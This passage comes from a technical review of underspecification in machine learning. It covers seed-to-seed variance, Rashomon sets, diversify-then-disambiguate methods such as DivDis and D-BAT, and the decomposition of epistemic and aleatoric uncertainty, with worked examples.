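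A developer who uses one stress test to choose a model may therefore choose one that relies on a different shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with random first-layer weights, and found that a small shift in the inputs can triple the error of one network while hardly affecting others with the same held-out error. This shows that equally accurate models can have different weak points, although the shift has to be designed for the particular network, so real inputs may never contain it.

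### Variation caused by small test sets

Retrained models would get different test scores even if they were all equally good, because each would get different examples right by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured this effect by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the high-scoring runs were not producing better networks.

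In these fully trained networks, an error on one image had almost no effect on the chance of an error on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

This suggests a way to separate real variation from luck. Let V be the variance of test accuracy between runs on n test examples, and let vᵢ be the variance between runs of the score on example i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Jordan proves that

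(n / (n − 1)) × (V − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ)

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the models' accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test examples came. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have given 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.033 points.

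Variation under distribution shift remains after the correction. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. The correction can also distinguish stable pipelines from unstable ones. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a small set of sentence pairs, the observed standard deviation was 0.80 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.24 for the larger one. The real standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the variation a developer would have seen in the smaller version was due to chance.

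D'Amour and colleagues' result on pixelated images also passes this check. Those images are altered copies of the 50,000 in the ordinary test set. At an accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and the observed value was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, the spread was only 0.2 points, so the researchers needed a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread after randomly reassigning errors between the models. The ResNet-50 networks varied more than chance would explain on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary images (p = 0.20).

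Their medical results are less certain. They trained a screening model for diabetic eye disease ten times and tested it on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The AUC varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set, but there were only 287 of them, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. This difference in size would make the spread about 3.6 times larger if all of it came from independent errors. The difference between the two standard deviations was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but this does not rule out an effect of test-set size, because a smaller test set is expected to give a larger standard deviation even when the models are equally good. Better evidence comes from comparing how two of the models' predicted probabilities related to the actual rate of disease. The two models were nearly the same in this respect on the four familiar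 types of camera but clearly different on the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in a skin-condition classifier's accuracy within each of four skin types with the spread in random groups of the same size. Only one skin type showed more variation than expected, with a p-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low even if skin type had no effect on the spread, and they call the result exploratory.

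Seed variation also matters when researchers claim that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds the variance between seeds for both methods to a formula for the probability that such a claim is false. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even with unlimited test data. By this formula, a method that leads by 1 point then has a 24% chance of being the worse one, and the lead must exceed 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the lead must exceed 3 points.

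These thresholds are probably too strict. The estimates of seed variation came from studies that tested on 16 to 188 patients, and by Jordan's analysis, some of that variation is luck with the test cases. The original formula already allowed for such luck, so the new one counts some of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets. Researchers can also lower the thresholds by training each method several times. With ten seeds per method, the 2.3 points needed with unlimited test data would fall to 0.7. Seed variation doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between two finished models, because it will use one of them without retraining it.

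### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

Retraining finds only the models that a pipeline happens to return. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, consider every good model in a class, whether or not any pipeline would find it. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a class of models F, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε, it contains every f in F with

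expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f₀ + ε.

If f₀ is the best model in the class, these are all the models whose loss is within ε of the best possible.

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues replace the feature's value in each example with the value from another, randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but destroys its connection with the label. Model reliance is the expected loss after this swap divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means the swap doubles the model's expected loss.

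Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class uses the cue, and training with more seeds will not produce a good model that doesn't. If the highest value is close to 1, developers can drop the cue with little loss in performance. Fisher and colleagues also allow reliance to be defined as the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio, in which case a value of 0, rather than 1, means no reliance.

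In Case 2 of the two-feature example, the cue is the better predictor. If each error counts as a loss of 1, rule S has an expected loss of 0.05, which rises to 0.50 after the swap, so its reliance on the cue is 10. The rules C-and-S and C-or-S each go from 0.075 to 0.30, so their reliance is 4. Rule C stays at 0.10, so its reliance is 1.

| Tolerance ε | Rules in the Rashomon set | Lowest reliance on the cue | Highest reliance on the cue |
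|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | S | 10 | 10 |
| 0.03 | S, C-and-S, C-or-S | 4 | 10 |
| 0.05 | All four | 1 | 10 |

Whether the model must use the background cue therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. Every good rule uses the background if the tolerance is 1 or 3 points, but a tolerance of 5 points also allows rule C, which ignores the background.

In Case 1, where both features are perfect predictors, all four rules have zero loss, so only the difference version is defined. At any tolerance, the difference ranges from 0 for rule C to 0.5 for rule S, because some perfect rules ignore the cue and others use only the cue. As Fisher and colleagues stress, this range does not depend on the fitting algorithm, so it cannot show whether a given pipeline is underspecified.

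Swapping a feature's values between examples can create inputs that never occur in the training data, such as a waterbird on land in Case 1. Fisher and colleagues define a second measure that avoids this by swapping the feature only between examples that agree on all the other features. This measure would miss the shortcut in Case 1, because birds of the same kind always have the same background and the swap changes nothing. To find such shortcuts, an investigator needs inputs like the waterbird on land.

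Model class reliance can also help outsiders study a model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They computed the range of reliance on race and sex among models that predicted the COMPAS score fairly well, and concluded that these features and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they considered relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

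They could calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible regression models, but calculating it for neural networks was an open problem. The usual substitute is to train many networks and record the lowest and highest reliance among them. Apart from measurement error, this can only make the range look narrower than it is.

### Why agreement between seeds proves little

If ten bird classifiers trained with different seeds all rely on the background, up to 26% of runs could still produce a classifier that doesn't, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 such runs, the limit falls to 6%. But more runs can reveal only the kinds of model that a change of seed can produce, and the Rashomon set may contain many others. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their own experiments as an underestimate of underspecification.

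The random seed can control the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout (the random switching off of units during training). In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time, training 100 networks for each. Among the networks within a set tolerance of the best accuracy, they counted the test examples on which at least two networks disagreed. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed on more examples, even though a smaller group has fewer chances to disagree. Changing only the data order would therefore have made the models look more consistent than they were.

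The source of randomness made less difference for image networks. On CIFAR-10, networks with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on up to about half of the test images, whichever source the researchers varied. This is consistent with earlier work, which Jordan replicated, showing that changing a single bit of the initial weights can cause as much variation as changing the whole seed if training lasts long enough.

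For pretrained models, the seed used in pretraining matters too. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, BERT models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations. Fine-tuning one public BERT model a hundred times would therefore show only part of the variation.

Changing the optimizer can have a larger effect than changing the seed. In the study of share volatility, Cortesi and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same initial weights and data order but different optimizers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two networks' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs with either optimizer. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Portfolios based on different networks' forecasts could have similar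 risk-adjusted returns before costs but require very different amounts of trading. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight penalty separately for each optimizer, so those settings may explain some of the effect.

A direct search can find models that none of these changes would produce. Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, trained ten networks in the ordinary way to classify breast tumours from gene activity and listed the 25 genes with the largest input weights in each. Nine genes were on all ten lists, but this did not show that those genes were essential. They then trained three more networks with a penalty for giving large weights to the same genes as earlier models. No gene was on more than one of the three new lists, so each of the nine was missing from at least two of them.

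The new networks' test accuracies were 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, all within the range of the ordinary ones. The third did much worse on a part of the training loss that discourages the use of many genes, so it arguably doesn't belong in the Rashomon set. Even without it, the first two lists had no genes in common, so no single gene had to be near the top. Input weights are only a rough guide to what a network relies on, and a network could get the same information from other genes whose activity is correlated with the missing ones. The ten ordinary runs show that this pipeline consistently gives large weights to those nine genes, but not that an accurate model has to.

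Comparing models from different developers is not enough either. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, lists the decisions that determine which model a developer ends up with, including how to filter the data, which features to keep, which architecture to use and how to choose the final version. Developers make some of these decisions deliberately and some arbitrarily, but many by convention, such as adopting a popular architecture and its default settings. Models built independently can then behave alike because their developers followed the same conventions, even if the data would have allowed quite different models.

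## Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer can't use held-out accuracy to choose among equally accurate models. In Case 1 of the two-feature example, all four rules have the same accuracy, no matter how many ordinary images the developer collects. A developer who wants rule C, which uses only the bird, needs something else, such as images of another kind, a constraint on how the model may behave, or a person's judgement of the candidates. Otherwise, the training pipeline's inductive biases determine which rule the model learns.

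### Selecting by stress test

The simplest approach is to train several models, run them all on a stress test and keep the best, but the test has to resemble deployment. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained sets of classifiers on Camelyon17, a collection of images of tumour and normal tissue. They tested the classifiers on images from two further groups of hospitals, and the best classifier for one group was typically not the best for the other. But accuracy on 1% of the second group's images, fewer than 1,000, correlated at 0.999 with accuracy on the whole group. A small labelled sample from the hospitals of interest was therefore a better guide than a large sample from other hospitals.

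When a developer compares many models on a very small test, the top score may be due to chance. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, they make independent errors, and the test has 100 images. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best score will be about 89%. The developer needs fresh images to measure the chosen model's true accuracy.

Selection also fails when all the candidates are poor. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained two networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds without its conflict examples. Together they had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Picking the better one using labelled images from outside the training distribution raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied heavily on the background.

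### Imposing domain constraints

A constraint rules out candidate models before or during training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, applied this to a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment, using data from 85,432 patients. The model, a combination of many decision trees, sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, all else being equal, which doctors would not expect.

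The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. From the answers and further discussion, they chose nine features whose increase should only lower survival, including age, tumour stage and the level of a blood marker called PSA. They then retrained the model with constraints that prevented its predicted survival from rising as any of the nine increased. The AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints.

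They repeated the comparison on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model scored higher with 100 or 200 patients, and with more, the two performed about equally well. Their predictions for individual patients still differed at the largest sizes, so the constraints narrowed the choice of model in a way that held-out performance could not. Both models were tested on patients from the same database, so the experiment doesn't show that the constrained one would do better elsewhere.

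Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could choose between the models by inspection. Six clinicians reviewed a total of 216 patients and saw the five features that had most influenced each model's prediction. They could tell the models apart more easily for patients where the two models had reached their predictions in more different ways. A person's preference is therefore most useful when the candidate models visibly differ.

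This kind of constraint is hard to write for photographs, because no single pixel stands for the background. Labels are often easier to supply.

### Diversify, then disambiguate

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, first builds candidates that differ and then uses a few labels to choose one. It needs unlabelled images from the deployment distribution, where the cue no longer matches the label so closely. A single network has several "heads", final layers that each make their own prediction. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

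- the ordinary training loss of each head;
- λ₁ times the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled images;
- λ₂ times a penalty on any head whose mix of predicted labels differs from the expected mix.

Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, and is zero if the two are independent. Lee and colleagues chose it over plain disagreement because a head that reversed another head's answer on every unlabelled image would disagree with it completely while still using the same feature.

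In the two-feature example, all four inputs are equally common in deployment. The mutual information is 0.31 bits between rules C and C-and-S, 0.12 bits between C-and-S and C-or-S, and zero between C and S. No other pair reaches zero, so with two heads, this loss is lowest when one learns the bird (C) and the other learns the background (S).

The second step is to rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, have a person label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. In the example, one labelled conflict example is enough to choose between C and S. Labelling images at random also works but wastes labels, because only half the deployment images are conflict examples. Four randomly chosen images have a 6% chance of including no conflict examples.

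On Waterbirds without conflict examples in the training data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with two heads, compared with 36.0% for choosing between two ordinary networks. With four labels, it outperformed two methods that used 128 labelled images for further training. In another experiment, each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the two always matched in training. When they no longer matched, ordinary training did no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75%. A single label was enough to pick the better head.

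Heat maps of the regions that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person could have chosen between them without any new labels. Adebayo and colleagues showed that such maps are unreliable for finding unknown cues, but here the person knows which feature is intended and only has to compare two candidates.

DivDis depends on several different functions fitting the training data well. If only one function can achieve a low training loss, the heads cannot differ without becoming less accurate. DivDis was also no substitute for group labels on the ordinary version of CelebA, the dataset of faces. When developers used group labels to tune both methods, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

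### Training each model to disagree with earlier ones

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first gets ordinary training. The second minimises its own training loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If the two models give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that an image shows a waterbird, the penalty is

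−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each sampled its label from its own predicted probabilities. If both models assign a probability of 0.9 to the same label, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model assigns that label 0.1 instead, the penalty drops to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a setting identical to Case 1. If the first model uses only one of the two perfect features and the unlabelled data consist only of conflict examples, the second model will use only the other feature.

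The table shows accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for the better of two D-BAT models, which the researchers chose on validation data. In the first three datasets, the cue matched the label perfectly in training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT with unlabelled test images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Digit beside clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
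| Digit beside vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The last column shows whether the method needs images from the deployment distribution itself. For the vehicles, most of the improvement disappeared when the unlabelled images showed things like frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. For the coloured digits, this task covered only five digits, and ordinary training scored 27.1% on it.

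The researchers also describe how the method can fail. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can follow the first model's rule on the training images and reverse it on the unlabelled ones. It then satisfies both parts of the loss without learning a new feature.

### Counting distinct models

Teney and colleagues proposed measuring underspecification by the number of different models that fit the data. They train many models at once and penalise any two whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input. On its own, this penalty produces models that each depend on a few isolated pixels, so they add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. The more models that reach a low loss under both penalties, the more underspecified the task is.

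The main test used collages of four small pictures, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to give the label in training. Models trained in the ordinary way learned only the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was about 99.8% when the digit determined the label and about 50% when any of the other pictures did. With eight models, some further training and merging of the best ones, the method averaged 85.4% over the four tests, close to the 85.5% of models trained directly for each test. These figures assume that someone picks the best model for each test.

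Teney and colleagues left validating the count to future work, and the collages suggest that it would be hard to interpret. Only four pictures predicted the label, but the method worked well with 4 to 24 models, and larger sets divided the pictures into finer features. Like model class reliance, the count also describes the data and the type of model, not the pipeline.

### The objection that diverse models may all be useless

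DivDis and D-BAT can help only if one of the diverse candidates is good. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested when this happens. They assumed the best candidate would always be chosen, so any failure came from the step that generates the candidates.

They found that each method works best with a different kind of unlabelled data. D-BAT needs images in which the cue always points to the wrong label, and DivDis needs images in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. The two-feature example shows why: if the unlabelled images are all conflict examples, rules C and S always give opposite answers. This is ideal for D-BAT, but it raises the mutual information between the two rules to 1 bit, the highest possible value, so DivDis avoids the pair it should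 find.

Network architecture and pretraining also mattered. On Waterbirds without conflict examples and on Office-Home, a dataset of images of everyday objects, the second-best network was 10 to 20 points worse than the best, and no network was best on both. ImageNet performance did not predict which network would be best.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept one training set fixed and made two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. With the first set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 only 56.7%. With the second, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

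Training more candidates didn't improve D-BAT's worst-group accuracy for one network on Waterbirds, which was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled images, there can be 2n − 1 candidates that fit the training data, agree with each other on at most half of the images, and are each right on at most half. Case 1 contains such a set for two unlabelled images, one of a waterbird on land and one of a land bird on water. Rule S gets both wrong, and C-and-S and C-or-S each get one right. No two of these three rules agree on more than one image, so the set is as diverse as the theorem requires, but it doesn't include rule C.

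Both methods can still be useful despite this objection, since they had large successes on real images. But the objection means a developer has to know roughly how the cue behaves in the unlabelled data and check that at least one candidate does well on labelled conflict examples.

### Generated images and larger datasets

Suitable images can also be generated instead of collected. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained an image generator on data in which all the features matched the label perfectly. When they stopped training at the right time, the generator produced some combinations of features missing from the data, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had. Stopping too early gave poor images, and training for too long gave mostly combinations already in the data.

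They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images. Without this training, every network relied mainly on the easiest cue. Training for disagreement made at most 11% of the networks switch to another feature on a dataset of coloured shapes, and at most 23% and 9% on two datasets of faces. When the networks were trained to disagree on real images without the correlation, the two figures for faces rose to 38% and 14%. The networks also became less accurate on ordinary data. In the setting that gave 23%, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.6%, so the candidates were no longer equally accurate. Generated images can thus partly replace collected ones, but most of the networks still relied mainly on the easiest cue.

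Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, removed the need for separate images by making models disagree on the training images that are hardest for the ensemble. To save computation, their method compares only one random pair of models at each step. They tested it on ImageNet by retraining the last two layers of a large pretrained network. Versions of D-BAT and DivDis adapted to this setting hardly diversified, with five models giving an average of 1.04 different predictions per image on slightly corrupted images. The new method could raise this to 5.00, but at that setting its accuracy on ordinary validation images was 1.0%.

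Milder settings were more useful. On a set of photographs that earlier networks tended to get wrong, averaging 50 models trained this way gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for 50 models trained with varied settings and 37.9% for a single model. But the method did not find a better individual model. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best of five models for each test, it was only about as good as the strongest alternatives.

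### Why averaging is not choosing

Averaging works well if the candidates make different mistakes, because the others outvote any one candidate's mistake. It works badly if most of them share a mistake. If seven of ten bird classifiers use the background and three use the bird, a majority vote follows the background on every conflict example.

Averaging two fully confident models, one of each kind, gives a probability of 0.5 on a conflict example. This is a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which model is right, because the squared error is always 0.25, whereas picking a model at random gives an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. But if one label shows which model is right, using that model reduces the error to zero. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, the better D-BAT model scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 93.1% on Camelyon17, while the average of the two models scored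 87.5% and 91.9%.

Sometimes labels cannot be collected, for example when a model has to adjust to new conditions while in use. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model by changing a few of its parameters to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on blurred images with five seeds. All five runs ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident run was 34.6% accurate, so confidence could not be used to pick the most accurate one.

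Shamsi and colleagues keep several adapted copies of the parameters, push them apart and average their predictions. For one network that adapted to a single image at a time, this raised average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption from 60.6% to 63.4%. Averaging copies without pushing them apart already gave 62.2%, more than half of the gain. But averaging could not make up for adaptation that had failed in every copy. In a test on foggy images where the mix of classes also shifted, another network scored 33.6% without adaptation and 1.0% after ordinary adaptation. Versions that averaged several copies, either plain or separated by their outputs or parameters, scored between 1.4% and 4.3%.

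Averaging the models' predictions gives each person one answer, but the models still disagree, so someone refused a loan could point to an equally accurate model that would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) changes the models themselves to reduce this disagreement. Its main method finds the two models that disagree most and uses labelled validation examples to check which is less accurate where they differ. It then moves that model's predictions towards the labels and the group average, and keeps the change only if the model's error falls.

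On four datasets about people, with 25 models each, this reduced the rate of disagreement by between 91% and 99.8%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to simple averaging. The method does not correct a bias that all the models share, so Haghighat and colleagues combine it with two other methods. One adjusts each model using the labels of similar validation examples, and the other changes labels that the models as a group confidently contradict.

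All three methods use data from the training distribution, so they can settle a disagreement only when those data are relevant to it. In Case 1, the four rules agree on every validation image, so the methods have nothing to reconcile. Changing the labels that models contradict could do harm on a dataset like Waterbirds. If most of the good models used the background, they would confidently contradict the labels of the 56 waterbirds on land. The method would then relabel those images as land birds, although they could have shown which model was right.

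## What epistemic uncertainty measures capture and omit

Disagreement between trained models is also the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If ten bird classifiers give different answers for a photograph, whether more data would help depends on why they disagree, although many developers take the disagreement itself as a sign that it would. The measure also misses some errors, because all ten classifiers can give the same wrong answer.

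For an input x, let p be the true probability that the label is 1. The aleatoric uncertainty at x is the entropy of p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 bits if the input fixes the label and 1 bit if p is 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p itself, so a single estimate of p cannot express it. Most methods therefore use a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictions. Bayesian methods get one by starting from prior beliefs about the model's weights and updating them on the data. A deep ensemble, which consists of networks trained on the same data with different seeds, gives a cruder one, with each network's prediction counted as equally plausible.

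### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The standard measure splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + mutual information.

The first term on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty, measured as how much we would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which model is right. Suppose two classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a picture shows a waterbird. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

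| Two models' predictions | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Mutual information is largest when fully confident models contradict each other, but not everyone accepts that this is the greatest ignorance. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) compares two people who are about to see a coin toss. One thinks any degree of bias in the coin is equally likely. The other is sure the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which. The first person seems to know less about the coin, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

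The sizes of the aleatoric and epistemic parts also depend on how one measures error. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the entropy split from the logarithmic loss and a similar variance split from the squared loss. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of the label is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is therefore 64% by variance, compared with 53% by entropy.

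Their derivation has a third term, which they call grounding. It is the distance between the average prediction and the true probability. With the logarithmic loss, the grounding term for our two classifiers is zero if the true probability is 0.5 and 0.74 bits if it is 0.9. The other two terms are the same in both cases because they depend only on the predictions. Estimating the grounding term requires information about the real labels.

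### Repeated labels

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a way to check the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty against real labels. Suppose, as in their example, that a model gives a 50% probability that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. This could mean that all the scans given this prediction are ambiguous, or that half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model doesn't separate them. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both cases, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

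A second, independent label for each scan can show whether the scans are ambiguous or each has a clear answer. Two doctors will agree half the time if every scan has a 50% chance of a positive label, and always if each scan has a clear answer. If half the scans have a 90% chance of a positive label and the other half a 10% chance, the doctors will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches the real mix of probabilities among all inputs that get the same prediction. They prove that the model's aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over those inputs, for any data distribution. With a variance-like measure of uncertainty, two labels per input are enough to make the estimate approximately correct on average. But some outcomes, such as whether a patient survives, happen only once, so a second label is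 impossible.

### Noise, bias and variance

Models can all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement is zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), build their criticism of current methods on this point. Suppose a network predicts a number whose true average at input x is f, with noise of variance σ² around it. Now imagine repeating the whole of training many times, each time with a new training sample and a new seed. If f̂ is the prediction from one run and f̄ is the average over all runs, the expected squared error is

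σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂).

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is aleatoric. Jiménez and colleagues count bias and variance as epistemic because better knowledge would reduce them. Bias can arise because no model in the chosen class fits the truth, or because limited data and regularization keep training from finding one that does.

The variance splits further:

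Var(f̂) = average over datasets of the variance between seeds + variance between datasets of the average over seeds.

The first part is procedural variance, and the second is data variance. A deep ensemble can show only procedural variance, because all its members train on the same data.

In Case 3 of the two-feature example, the bird always gives the right label and the background does so 95% of the time. Suppose a pipeline learns to use the background unless its training sample contains a waterbird on land. A sample of 20 images has a 60% chance of containing none, so the prediction for a new waterbird on land depends on which sample the developer drew. The variance of that prediction across samples is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 for a yes-or-no answer. But once the sample is fixed, every seed gives the same prediction, so an ensemble whose members differ only in seed shows no disagreement.

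Jiménez and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much of the variance a deep ensemble misses. They generated data from a known curve that is hard to learn but almost noise-free on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. They drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each, using different random initializations. They then compared the spread of all 200 networks, their reference for the full variance, with the spread of a deep ensemble of 10 networks.

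| Training examples | Reference variance | Deep ensemble's variance | Deep ensemble's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.147 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.100 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble showed about a sixth of the full variance. The average deviation was 0.147, so the average squared bias was at least 0.022, three times the ensemble's variance. Training each member on a different random resample of one dataset should capture some of the data variance, but ensembles trained this way did no better (0.006 and 0.003).

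The networks also estimated the noise, and bias distorted that estimate. A network trained this way learns a noise variance of about σ² + (f − f̂)², because it cannot separate its systematic error from random noise. At x = 0.2, on the hard part of the curve, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, but a network whose prediction is off by 0.5 there would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.50. The ensemble's estimated aleatoric uncertainty was therefore high, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty low, where better modelling would have helped most. As the datasets grew, the ensembles became more confident without always becoming more accurate in the hard region.

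Jiménez and colleagues' advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is sound for deep ensembles, but not for every method. In their own results with 100 examples, two approximate Bayesian methods gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far above the reference value of 0.041. The researchers attribute high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to a failure to learn the data.

Even as a measure of procedural variance, ensemble disagreement depends heavily on the training settings. For linear models with more weights than examples, Young proves that an ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty with the same data.

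Young also ran an experiment that matches our two classifiers. It reuses the earlier problem of a fact that the training data don't reveal, but the fact now sets the probability that the label is 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. The single prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5. Ensembles of eight networks had a mutual information of 0.33 bits early in training, but this fell to 0.0005 bits as all the networks approached 0.5, so almost all the uncertainty then counted as noise under the standard measure.

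### Trusting the spread locally

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) replies that second-order models can still be trusted locally if they are epistemically calibrated. A model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group of inputs that get the same set of predictions, the share with label 1 equals the average prediction. The variance of each group's predictions then equals their average squared distance from that share.

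Suppose one classifier gives each of 1,000 images a 0.9 probability of showing a waterbird, and another gives each 0.1. The variance of their predictions is 0.16. If 500 of the images show waterbirds, each classifier is off by 0.4, so the average squared error is also 0.16. If 900 do, the first classifier is exactly right and the second is off by 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.32, twice the variance.

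Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of predictions contains no information about the label beyond what the average prediction already gives. The spread therefore cannot reveal bias, as Jiménez and colleagues also find. However, Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for that particular input, while Hoarau compares it with the average for a group. If half the birds are waterbirds, a useless ensemble that predicts 0.5 for every bird passes Hoarau's test with zero variance, even though the true probability for each bird is 0 or 1.

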